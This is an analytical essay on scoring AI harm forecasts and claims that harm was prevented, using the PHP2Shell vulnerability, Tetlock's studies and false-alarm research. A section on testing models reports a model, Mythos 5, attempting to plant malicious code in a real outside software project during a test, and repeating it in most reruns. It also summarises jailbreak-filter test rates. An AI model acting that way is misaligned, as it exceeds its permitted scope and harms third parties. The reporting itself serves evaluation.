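Details leaked before the fix was ready, and PHP's developers rushed it out on October 21. The forecasts were alarming but mostly vague. Some people expected attacks within 15 minutes of the release, according to *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026), from the Japanese site @IT. Britain's cybersecurity agency advised organizations that could not install the fix to take their systems offline. The security company Sophos said many in the industry braced for mass exploitation, as quoted in SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

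One forecast from that day was specific enough to check. PwnDefend's *How likely is successful mass exploitation of PHP2SHELL?* (2026), which a security consultant drafted mostly with Claude, called mass crashes of websites "near-certain" and widespread theft of data from servers' memory plausible. According to the assessment, reliable takeovers of every kind of site were unlikely, but a well-resourced attacker might manage them within weeks for one or two common set-ups, probably including WordPress.

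The response was fast and disruptive. The Metropolitan Police in London and Dutch government services took websites offline. The bank Mitsubishi UFJ and Japan's finance ministry suspended some online services, according to The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, counted millions of attempts within a day. Amazon reported that one attempt came four days before the official disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026).

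Very few of these attempts worked. On October 22, Germany's cybersecurity agency called the flaws "more complicated than expected to exploit", and German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). The first confirmed break-ins came to light on October 26. Attackers had taken control of 25 machines, nearly all of them Palo Alto Networks firewalls (TechRadar, 2026, *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers*). About three weeks after the repair, ITPro still counted only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

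PwnDefend was right to doubt universal takeovers and to expect that attackers would succeed against one particular product, though it guessed WordPress sites rather than firewalls. It also predicted that mass crashes were nearly certain, but accounts of that week contain less evidence of these. Many sites went down, mostly because their owners switched them off.

In *Weekly Update 527*, a blog post from October 27, the security researcher Troy Hunt (2026) doubts that the outcome was mild only because people had taken the threat seriously. He argues that a "massive trove" of neglected sites had stayed exposed, and that attackers would have had every opportunity to break into them if the flaws had been easy to use. He does not name anyone who had made this prevention claim.

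He argues by comparison with people who did not respond, and the numbers support his argument. Nearly a week after the repair, the internet-scanning company Censys found 11.2 million PHP services running a fixed version and 32.5 million running a vulnerable one, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Another 60 million did not reveal their version. Upgrades had surged to about 4.3 million a day for two days and then dropped sharply. If the repairs alone had prevented a disaster, attackers should have taken over a visible share of the 32.5 million vulnerable services.

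Several objections are possible. Some services that looked vulnerable were safe, because suppliers can repair a program without changing its version number. Cloudflare, Amazon and Google helped build temporary defenses for systems that could not be updated quickly, and these may have protected some owners who did nothing. Professional operators also did better than the Censys figures suggest. In Wiz's data, the number of vulnerable machines fell by about 67% in the first week, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026). The neglected sites may also have been less worth attacking.

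Hunt was also writing only six days after the repair. Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of a security company, warned in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed break-ins usually surface weeks or months later. Stolen passwords are a particular worry because in one form of the attack, the intruder only reads a server's memory and leaves no program for investigators to find, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* explains. Owners of neglected sites are the least likely to notice such a break-in.

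These objections weaken the comparison but do not overturn it. Secret theft could go unnoticed for months, but criminals who take over millions of websites generally use them for something, such as sending spam or spreading more attacks, and other people notice. The way the attack works also explains the lack of visible harm. Attackers have to adapt the method to each kind of server, and a failed attempt tends to crash the target. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, but he had set them up to make the attack easy.

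The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that the rush to repair prevented an internet-wide takeover in those first weeks. It supports a narrower claim, that updating firewalls or closing their management pages to outsiders prevented some break-ins, because the attack worked on real firewalls that had vulnerable software and management pages open to the internet. Nobody can say how many more firewalls would have been broken into without these fixes. Both conclusions could change, because the head of the security company Trail of Bits says the company has an unreleased version of the attack that works reliably on ordinary servers. If criminals build one too, the websites repaired in October will be safer than the rest, and that difference would be good evidence that the repairs prevented harm.

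### Testing the same model with and without safeguards

Nobody could rerun the year 2000 without the Y2K repairs, but AI developers can approximate that kind of comparison by testing a model before and after adding safeguards. In early 2025, Anthropic tested a version of Claude on 10,000 artificial prompts designed to trick it into giving dangerous scientific information. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without a new set of filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The 86% figure estimates what would happen without the filters, and most disputes over prevented harm lack such an estimate.

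Such a test covers only one step on the way to harm. It shows that the filters stop the kinds of prompts the company thought of, and that the model would otherwise have answered them. A trial like Active Site's is needed to find out whether those answers would have helped anyone build a weapon. If the model doesn't help even without safeguards, it has no dangerous capability to contain, so the safeguards can't explain the absence of harm. If it helps only when the safeguards are removed, they may have prevented harm.

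Researchers can also return a model to one moment in a past incident and run it again. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried and failed to plant malicious code in a real software project outside the test. The test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. Anthropic later restarted the model many times from a point shortly before the attack. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 attacked again in 83% of the runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Researchers could use the same method to measure how often the attack happens with the safeguards on. A scorer would then have a measured chance of harm with and without a response.

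Openly released models are useful as a comparison group because anyone can download them and their makers cannot monitor how people use them. If an open model has a dangerous ability for a year and no harm follows, safeguards on other companies' models are probably not the reason. Brown University's copy of GPT-2 served as such a comparison in 2019. The comparison works only if the open model is as capable as the closed ones, but open models usually lag behind the best closed models.

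PHP2Shell shows such a gap between leading and open models. The main obstacle for attackers was adapting the method to each new target. When the security company Hacktron measured how long AI would take to do this, the leading models needed hours and the open models it tried could not do it. This suggests another prevention claim, which nobody seems to have made yet: that safeguards on the leading models stopped criminals from using them to attack far more websites. The claim is undecided, and Hacktron sells security services, but it can be tested when the next generation of open models arrives. If those models can adapt the attack and criminals still leave millions of unrepaired sites alone, the safeguards were not what prevented wider attacks.

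AI companies also keep records of misuse they have blocked, while Y2K engineers had no equivalent. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted many cyberattacks over the previous six months. One user, whom it linked to a Russian state hacking group, had probed the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government bodies, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *Orosz hackerek a Claude MI-asszisztensével fokozták Ukrajna elleni támadásaikat*. Reports like this show that people with harmful aims try to use AI. They are also much better evidence that a particular attack was prevented than the absence of harm alone.

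Counts of blocked attempts tend to overstate how much harm a company prevented, because a blocked user can try elsewhere. Suppose a company blocks 200 attempts at serious attacks, and tests show that 5% would have succeeded with the model's help. The company might announce that it prevented ten attacks. But if 60% of the blocked users switch to another model that works just as well, and the rest give up, it prevented only 200 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 4. The number is lower still if some of the rest succeed without AI instead of giving up. To make its figure more credible, a company could let outside investigators find out what a sample of blocked users did next.

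## What accepting prevention claims does to a track record

People judge forecasters by their whole track records. Each accepted prevention claim excuses only one miss, but a handful can turn a poor record into a good one. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the startup Preseen is trying to score news pundits' past predictions to decide whose views to feed into its AI forecasts. If the scoring excused a pundit's misses as prevented harms, her views could enter those forecasts and mislead people who had never heard of her.

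### One record under three rules

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 harms from AI a 70% chance, a rival gives each a 30% chance, and six of them occur. The first forecaster says that people prevented ten of the other 14. The table shows each forecaster's average Brier score under three ways of treating those ten.

| Treatment of the ten claims | Harms counted | Forecaster's score | Rival's score |
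|---|---|---|---|
| Score them as misses | 6 of 20 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Void them | 6 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Count them as hits | 16 of 20 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

On the plain score she does much worse than her rival, and worse than someone who answers 50% to everything and always scores 0.25. Voiding the ten claims puts her ahead of her rival, because those questions are among her worst results and his best. Eight voids would bring them level, and nine would put her ahead. If the scorer counts the claims as hits instead, five would be enough to put her ahead.

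Her calibration changes just as much. The share of harms counted as having occurred rises from 30% to 60% and then to 80%, so her 70% forecasts go from badly overconfident to slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

If she published the 20 forecasts as unconditional, her score is 0.37 whether or not the prevention claims are true. The claims matter if she was forecasting what would happen without a response, or if her wording was ambiguous.

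### When some of the claims are true

Voiding all ten of her claims gives the wrong answer, even though some may be correct. Suppose each of the 20 harms had a 50% chance of occurring without a response, and ten would have occurred. People responded to 12 of them. Six of those 12 would have occurred without a response, and the responses stopped four of those six. Four of her ten claims are therefore true, and the other six concern harms that would not have occurred even without a response. A fair test of her no-response forecasts would compare her 70% with 50%.

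| What the scorer does | Harms counted | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scores everything as it turned out | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Voids all ten claims | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Counts all ten claims as hits | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Voids only the four true claims | 6 of 16 | 37.5% |
| Counts only the four true claims as hits | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Voids all 12 cases with a response | 4 of 8 | 50% |

Voiding all ten claims makes the dangers look greater than they were, because it removes six false alarms along with the four prevented harms. Voiding only the four true claims, if a scorer could identify them, would make the dangers look too small, because it would remove four cases of real danger and keep every false alarm.

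Two of the methods give the correct 50%. One counts the four true claims as hits, which requires the scorer to know which claims are true. The other voids every case with a response, including the two in which the harm happened anyway, so the scorer only has to know whether people responded. The forecaster and her rival both score 0.29 on the eight cases that remain, which is fair because 70% and 30% are equally far from 50%. The partial-credit formula also gives each of them 0.29 if judges put the chance that each claim is true at 40%.

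Voiding every case that people responded to works here because the harms in those cases were no more likely to happen than the others. If people respond mostly to the worst dangers, the remaining cases will be the mild ones, and an accurate forecaster will look alarmist.

### Experts who said they were almost right

For *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), the psychologist Philip Tetlock went back to experts whose forecasts for the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada had come due. In the Soviet case, the experts who had been wrong agreed much more strongly than those who had been right that history had almost gone the other way, yet the two groups remained about equally confident.

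Tetlock studied near misses and similar defenses, not prevention claims. An expert can say that an event almost happened without claiming that anyone stopped it, let alone that a warning did. But both defenses judge a forecast by what might have happened instead of what did, and people are most tempted to use them when their forecasts have failed.

He also cautioned that such defenses may be sound. Quebec's separatists lost the 1995 referendum on leaving Canada by about one percentage point, so an expert who had forecast a breakup could reasonably call it close. The difference between the groups in the Soviet result is suspicious because, if the Soviet Union's fate really was a close call, it was equally close for the experts who had guessed correctly.

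### "I made the right mistake"

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports almost 20 years of forecasts by political experts. It divides the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them. The foxes forecast more accurately. LeCompte's review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, lists seven excuses that experts gave for their misses. The hedgehogs relied on these excuses more than the foxes did.

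Some experts excused a wrong forecast by saying "I made the right mistake", meaning that the opposite error would have been worse. Someone who predicted a blackout caused by AI could say that unnecessary safeguards cost less than a blackout would have. A forecaster who claims the outcome was prevented instead denies having misjudged the danger.

Tetlock tried adjusting the scores to allow for the right-mistake defense and for near misses. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that none of his attempts closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes. According to LeCompte, partial credit for near misses helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but the credit had to be implausibly large before they caught up. Extra points for bold predictions that came true did not make up for the bold ones that failed. Adjusting for hard questions helped both groups. Adjusting for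 disputes over what had actually happened made little difference, because foxes and hedgehogs disputed the facts about equally often.

In the 20-forecast example, a scorer could accept the right-mistake defense by giving less weight to scores on harms that did not occur. If he halves those scores, the forecaster averages 0.20 and her rival 0.18, so she is still behind. She moves ahead only if a score on a harm that did not occur counts for less than three-sevenths as much as a score on one that did.

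A scoring rule with such weights is also no longer proper. If the true chance of a harm is q and scores on harms that don't occur have weight a, a forecaster gets her best expected score by publishing

q ÷ (q + a(1 − q)).

If a is three-sevenths, someone who believes that a harm is 30% likely should publish 50% to score best. The weights may reflect a reasonable view about which mistakes are worse, but they reward forecasters for exaggerating. A government that fears a blackout more than wasted money can allow for that when it decides how to respond to an honest forecast of 30%.

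### How far experts changed their minds

Tetlock also compared how far experts changed their minds with how far they should have, which he calculated using Bayes' rule and the probabilities they had given beforehand. When events surprised them, foxes moved 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%, and some hedgehogs became more confident. When events matched their expectations, according to LeCompte, hedgehogs moved 80% of the distance and foxes 60%.

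These habits add up. Suppose a hedgehog starts with 50% confidence in her theory of AI risk. An outcome that is four times as likely under her theory as under its rival should raise her confidence to 80%, but she raises it only to 74%. The next outcome is four times as likely under the rival theory. Someone who followed Bayes' rule throughout would be back at 50%, but the hedgehog is at about 68%, so one success and one failure of equal weight have made her considerably more confident in her theory. A fox would end up at about 48%.

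A forecaster who claims prevention can treat every harm that occurs as proof of the danger and every harm that doesn't as proof that the safeguards worked. In a talk summarized in the Long Now Foundation's *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007), Tetlock described political advisers of the 1980s as living in an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which no result could change their opinions. Those on the left had thought Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, those on the right had thought the Soviet Union was permanent, and both sides explained away what happened.

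### Who keeps score of AI forecasts

Several people now publish records of AI forecasts, but few of the forecasts they have scored could lead to a prevention claim. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects prominent public predictions and labels each one "hit", "missed", "on track" or "pending". The September 4 issue has 11 forecasts, and the site had settled five of them, one as a hit and four as misses. The site gives a grading rule for each forecast, uses two AI models as blind checkers, and keeps a dated history of changes to its verdicts.

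The ledger has no label for a void forecast or a disputed prevention claim. This has not mattered so far, because the five settled forecasts are about what AI would be able to do or how people would use it. If the deadline for a warning passed without the predicted harm, the warning would presumably be marked "missed". That is correct for an unconditional forecast, but not for a forecast of harm "unless companies act" if companies did act.

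One verdict already mixes AI's ability with people's response to it. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger lists the forecast as missed, based on whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and cites a 17.3% rise in their number between 2014 and 2023. But Hinton was predicting how well AI would read scans, and the number of radiologists also depends on what hospitals, regulators and patients choose to do. He may have been wrong about the technology too, but the rise in radiologists cannot establish that.

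The summary figure, one hit in five, is also weak evidence of anyone's calibration. If all five forecasters had given their predictions a 20% chance, the expected number of hits would be one. The ledger covers the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

The list of forecasts can also change. On August 15 the AI Forecast Ledger had 12 forecasts, with the same five settled. Dropping an open forecast does not affect the current hit rate, but dropping one that was about to fail would make the forecaster's record look better than it should. Ledger maintainers should therefore keep removed forecasts visible, with the reason for each removal.

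In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, starting with his own. He judged that about three of his informal predictions from March 2025 were on track and three or four were too slow. He had also given a research panel five formal forecasts, each with a range. Progress was within his range on three and much faster than he forecast on the other two. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

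Todd volunteers his failures, including one that is not among those five. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them. Scored on that solution, his forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86. His own method is looser than Brier scoring, because a forecaster can nearly always land inside a range by making it wide, and because "on track" is a verdict given before the deadline.

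Nearly all the forecasts Todd scored concerned capabilities, revenue or adoption. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to take company leaders seriously about next year's models, but a much weaker reason to believe their forecasts of catastrophes next year or their claims to have prevented earlier ones.

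### Separate records for technology and for people

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who forecast AI well have mostly been right about technology. The example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, four years before *AI 2027*. He correctly predicted that chatbots would turn into agents and roughly how much computing power the largest models would need. He wrongly predicted that the internet would split into separate ideological zones and that AI would shift people's political views. In Nardo's account, *AI 2027* is similarly weak outside technology. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026.

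Kokotajlo had also predicted a big surge in AI propaganda. "I think I basically missed this," he said later, adding that it had happened on a smaller scale than he feared. He could have pointed to the work AI companies and social networks had done against propaganda, but in the remarks Nardo quotes, he counts the forecast as a miss.

Two scenarios involving the same forecaster are a small sample, and Nardo chose which predictions to list. But Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found something similar in a very different subject. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 on nuclear weapons, against 0.057 for other forecasters. On borders, specialists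 scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed for a bomb rests on firmer science than the politics of moving a border.

According to LeCompte, however, the 2005 book reports that people who forecast well in their own field also tended to do well outside it, so a good record on technology is some evidence of general skill. But it cannot replace a record of forecasting how governments and companies behave, and prevention claims depend on that behavior as much as on the technology.

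A combined score can hide which part of a forecast was wrong, as an example from Tetlock and colleagues shows. In 1997, one forecaster might have given North Korea's regime a 20% chance of surviving ten years, and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it did. Another might have reversed the two numbers. Both would have given an 18% chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea by 2007. The regime survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so both would score 0.67 on the combined forecast. If the two parts are scored separately, the first forecaster gets 0.01 on the bomb and 0.64 on the regime, and the second gets the reverse.

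Forecasters of AI harm should have separate records for what AI can do, how people respond and the harm itself. A forecaster who correctly predicted a model's hacking ability but wrongly expected companies to ignore it would score well on the ability and badly on the response. She could not use the good score to argue that she must have been right about the harm.

### Four reporting rules

A scorer who accepts prevention claims should publish the plain score beside any adjusted one. Tetlock and colleagues do this in the nuclear study. They rescored the forecasts as if Iran had become a nuclear power, and the specialists' lead barely changed. This was the only alternative history of its kind that they and their colleagues found moderately plausible. They then rescored the forecasts as if there had been a nuclear war, which specialists on nuclear weapons had rated less likely in 1997 than the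 other forecasters had.

| Outcome | Specialists' score | Other forecasters' score |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war by 2022 (what happened) | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Imagined war between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Imagined war between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The specialists' lead on the spread of nuclear weapons holds in both sets of results, while their lead on nuclear war depends on the war not having happened. The 1997 sample had only 34 forecasters, 11 of them specialists, so the reversal matters more than the exact figures. In the 20-forecast example, publishing 0.37 and 0.25 together shows readers that the forecaster's lead over her rival comes entirely from misses excused as prevented outcomes. The plain score should come first, because people will quote whichever score supports their view.

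The scorer should also count the excused misses. A reader who sees that ten of 14 misses were excused, and none of six hits, can tell that something is wrong, since people also responded to two of the harms that occurred. Publishing the number of excused misses needed to change the ranking also helps. Here the forecaster needs nine to pass her rival, so she would lose the lead if graders rejected two of her ten claims.

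The scorer has to apply the same standard to rival forecasters. Collins notes that Tetlock's experts often excused their own failed predictions as nearly right, but almost none said other people's should be excused the same way. If each side in the example makes its own excuses, both can look good. The forecaster voids ten misses and reports a score of 0.25. Her rival says the six harms occurred only because the victims were careless, voids those, and reports 0.09.

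Forecasts of safety need the same correction for prevention. Suppose a forecaster gives an attack a 5% chance if nobody responds, and investigators later establish that a response prevented it. He gets an almost perfect 0.0025 if he is scored on the fact that no attack occurred, but 0.90 if he is scored on the attack that would have happened without the response. If his 5% had been unconditional, already allowing for a response, he would deserve the 0.0025. A scorer who corrects only warnings for prevention will favor the more alarmed forecasters.

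Finally, somebody other than the forecaster should decide which claims to accept. Financial markets already expect this. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Settlement Methodology and Data Conventions* says that the firm, which settles bets on AI adoption, takes no positions in them and bans its employees from trading them. The firm publishes the exact question and threshold when a bet opens, and two researchers work out the result independently and must reach the same answer. But these bets are on quantities a survey can measure, such as the share of consumers who report using AI. Two independent judges of a prevention claim could agree because they had read the same company announcement.

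Independent graders will therefore often have to answer "undecided", and the scorer needs a way to report that. Suppose they find two of the ten claims supported, five undecided and three contradicted. The scorer can count the supported claims as hits, then show what the score would be if the undecided ones were also true.

| Claims counted as hits | Forecaster's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|
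| None | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| The two supported claims | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Those two and the five undecided claims | 0.23 | 0.35 |

The rival is ahead on the evidence so far. The forecaster would overtake him if at least three of the five undecided claims turned out to be true, so both know which investigations are worth paying for.

Tetlock and colleagues would go further and have both sides place "reputational bets" before the results arrive. Each side would say how likely it thinks various results are and how far each one would change its mind, and both would agree to limit the excuses they could make afterwards. Peer reviewers would then fill in a "Lakatosian scorecard", named after the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, grading how hard each side works to dismiss unwelcome results and whether its explanations lead to new, testable predictions. Tetlock and colleagues admit that the grading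 is subjective, since one reviewer may see dogmatism where another sees a reasonable defense, but they expect the extreme cases to be obvious.

A forecaster who said only that safeguards must have stopped the blackout would get a poor grade. She would get a better one by adding that, if she is right, within a year criminals will break into at least three power companies that lack the safeguards. Her critics could check this new forecast, which would go on the record with a deadline.

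## Whether a warning should be judged by accuracy or by usefulness

A track record measures accuracy, but someone who issues a warning usually cares more about stopping the harm. The philosopher Hans Jonas therefore thought it wrong to hold a miss against them. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), he argued that people prophesy doom to avert it, and that deriding them afterwards because things turned out well would be "the height of injustice". "To have been wrong may be their merit," he added, in the translation that Dinneen (2014) quotes in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*.

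### The prophet who hopes to be wrong

Jonas was thinking mostly of slow ecological damage and of biotechnology that might change human nature. The stakes were enormous and scientists could not predict the results with confidence, so he proposed taking prophecies of doom more seriously than prophecies of bliss. He held as an axiom that nobody may gamble with the existence or essence of humanity, so a disaster only had to be possible to deserve attention. He offered imagined disasters as illustrations, not proofs, and hoped people would learn from their fear what they most wanted to keep.

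A warning of this kind contains no probability, so it can't be scored. Jonas gives a good reason not to ridicule the person who made it, but the "may" in his last sentence matters, because an alarmist who was simply mistaken could quote him too.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy extends the argument in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. He points out that nobody thanks a prophet of doom if the disaster comes, and some people may blame him for causing it, but people laugh at him if it doesn't come. According to Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox*, Dupuy names this paradox "Jonah" after both Jonas and the biblical prophet. Jonah announced that Nineveh would fall, but the city repented and God spared it, which left Jonah angry and his prophecy false.

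Some warnings stay accurate even when people act on them. Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, gives the example of Bison futé, the French traffic service, which tells drivers how bad the roads will be if nobody changes plans. This no-response forecast stays true when drivers stay home. A prophet, by contrast, claims to announce the only future there will be. To be effective, he must be a false prophet, because he knows his own words will prevent the future he announces.

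Dupuy looks for a prophecy that remains true once people have heard it, much like a self-consistent forecast. The prophet would announce that humanity avoids the disaster, but would keep the disaster in the announcement with as little weight as possible. Dupuy says this weight is not a probability, so a scorer could not grade his prophecy either. He is much clearer about what to avoid. French "collapsologists" such as Yves Cochet say that global society is certain to collapse around 2030. Dupuy thinks that telling people this makes them give up, just as telling them that everything will be fine makes them careless. He offers no data on how audiences react, but he and Jonas clearly disagree with some of the people who use their argument to defend confident predictions of doom.

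### Belief, accuracy and value

Weather forecasters have more practical terms for what Jonas was defending. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates three things that people conflate when they call a forecast good. Consistency is the match between the published forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between the forecast and what happens. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions.

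Jonas's alarmist can claim to be useful even if her forecast is poor. Conversely, Peter Norvig's forecast for the year-2000 problem was accurate but of little help to a manager deciding whether to pay for repairs, because it assumed heavy spending on them.

The qualities are related, but not in a simple way. Murphy shows by example that when a forecaster gives forecasts that differ from her real beliefs, she changes both their quality and their value. He also warns that a forecast with a better score on a single measure of quality can be less valuable. Suppose an attack hits six banks in every hundred. A forecaster who gives every bank a 4% chance gets a better Brier score than one who gives every bank 20%, about 0.057 against 0.076. But if a bank should act on any risk above 5%, only banks that follow the second forecast will protect themselves.

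### When a 10% warning is worth heeding

The 5% comes from comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. According to *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, a guide from the European weather-forecasting center ECMWF, a user gains most from a forecast by acting whenever the probability of the event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss avoided. Suppose a safeguard costs a bank $1 million and would reliably prevent an attack that costs $20 million. The bank should buy it if the chance of an attack is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%.

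Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of ten banks a 10% chance of an attack. If all ten buy the safeguard, together they spend $10 million. If none does, they lose $20 million in total on average. About nine of the ten banks will probably have bought something they didn't need, but all ten were right to buy it. The forecaster was also right, and she would score only 0.01 for each bank that escaped, so she doesn't need Jonas to excuse her.

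This reasoning justifies acting on low probabilities, but not overstating them. Suppose another ten banks have older systems, on which the safeguard costs $3 million. They should buy it only if the risk is above 15%. The table shows each group's expected cost if the forecaster publishes the true 10% and if she exaggerates.

| Published risk | Ten banks with a $1 million safeguard | Ten banks with a $3 million safeguard |
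|---|---|---|
| 10% (true) | Buy it, pay $10 million | Don't buy it, lose $20 million on average |
| 70% (exaggerated) | Buy it, pay $10 million | Buy it, pay $30 million |

The exaggeration doesn't help the first group, which would have acted anyway, and it costs the second group $10 million. It also worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.45. She cannot know every reader's costs, so only the true probability lets each of them decide correctly.

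A warning can justify one response but not another. During the PHP2Shell scare, installing the update was cheap for most website owners, while taking a site offline could be very expensive. If a break-in would cost a company $1 million, a $2,000 update is worthwhile when the risk of a break-in is above 0.2%, but a $200,000 shutdown is worthwhile only when the risk is above 20%. Troy Hunt's evidence that few break-ins followed is therefore stronger evidence against the shutdowns than against the updates.

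The decision depends on how much the precaution lowers the risk. If the bank's $1 million safeguard stopped only half of attacks, the threshold would double to 10%. In the record of the invented AI cyberattack, the forecaster put the risk at 70% without the safeguards and 25% with them. If the safeguards account for that difference, they are worth buying at any price up to 45% of the damage. Her overall forecast of 34% doesn't help with this decision, because it already assumes that the companies will probably act.

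The threshold becomes tiny when the possible harm is huge, which brings the calculation close to Jonas's rule. If a catastrophe would do a million times as much harm as a precaution, the precaution is worthwhile at a risk of one in a million. No track record can show whether a forecaster can tell a risk of one in a million from one in a billion. Sometimes the precaution could also lead to a catastrophe. A government might hear that advanced AI could kill everyone, and also that delaying it could leave the world without a defense against a deadly pandemic. Taking doom seriously does not settle which warning to act on, so the government still needs the best estimates it can get of both risks.

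### Whether people need an exaggerated warning

The usual defense of exaggeration is that nobody acts on a 10% risk. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1998), writing a year before the year-2000 date change, complained that the media first ignore warnings, which forces alarmists to raise their pitch, and that the media then raise it further once they take up the story. A bank that ignores every risk below 50% would not spend $1 million to avoid a 10% risk with an expected loss of $2 million. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% but says 70% would get the bank to spend the money, saving it $1 million on average.

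According to Dinneen, Jonas even considered whether politicians in an ecological emergency might need the "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. But Jonas treated it as a last resort and wondered whether it underestimated people, writing, "Perhaps the grim truth can also inspire." Dinneen thinks that even the talk of lies and tyranny was a warning about what might become necessary if people did not change course freely.

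The forecaster's lie works only while the bank believes her. The chance that five warnings in a row will come to nothing is 59% if the true risk is 10%, but only about 0.2% if it is 70%. So after five quiet outcomes, a bank that was told 70% has good reason to stop listening, while one that was told 10% does not. Suppose the bank does stop listening, and the sixth warning concerns a real 50% risk of the same attack. Heeding that warning would have saved $9 million on average, more than the $5 million the five exaggerations saved.

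Exaggerating the size of a harm can immediately discourage people from preventing it. *Preferences for Prevention* (2023) describes an experiment that paid people for making good decisions about preventing disasters. Participants assumed that more damaging disasters would cost more to prevent, even when the researchers told them otherwise, so they overspent on large disasters that had cheap solutions. The researchers also found that stressing the damage too much undermined prevention, because people concluded that the problem was too big to solve. The experiment concerned the size of the damage, so it is weaker evidence about exaggerated probabilities. But a forecaster who describes an AI catastrophe as unstoppable risks the same reaction.

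Needless precautions can also do harm besides wasting money. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* lists five kinds of harm from public health measures: direct harm, psychological harm, harm to equality, harm to groups and social life, and the loss of whatever else the money could have bought. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* reports two experiments on electromagnetic fields. Hearing about precautionary measures made people feel more threatened in the first experiment and trust health protection less in the second. People seem to treat a precaution as a sign that the danger is real, so a company that adds safeguards because of an exaggerated warning may spread the false alarm further.

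### What false alarms do to an audience

Most of the evidence on how much false alarms reduce trust in warnings comes from tornadoes. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. They suggest that people who have heard too many false alarms stop taking shelter, but they counted casualties and did not observe what people did after a warning.

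Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a warning in their area. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter, which supports Simmons and Sutter. But people did not seem to know how common false alarms were. When asked to rate their frequency from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. Their ratings also did not predict whether they acted. If false alarms make people complacent, one would expect people to notice them first, so something else about those counties may explain part of the result.

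A later study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and compared their answers with official records. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to act on a warning.

Surveys like these can't easily separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people in Britain to good or bad forecasts. Over ten imaginary seasons, participants saw a forecast of extreme weather and chose how much to pay for protection. For the first nine seasons, 28% of warnings were false alarms in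 a group with accurate forecasts, compared with 57% in another group. The second group then paid less for protection when warned, but this effect was small compared with that of the probability in the forecast. Its members still paid more when the forecast probability was 80% than when it was 60%.

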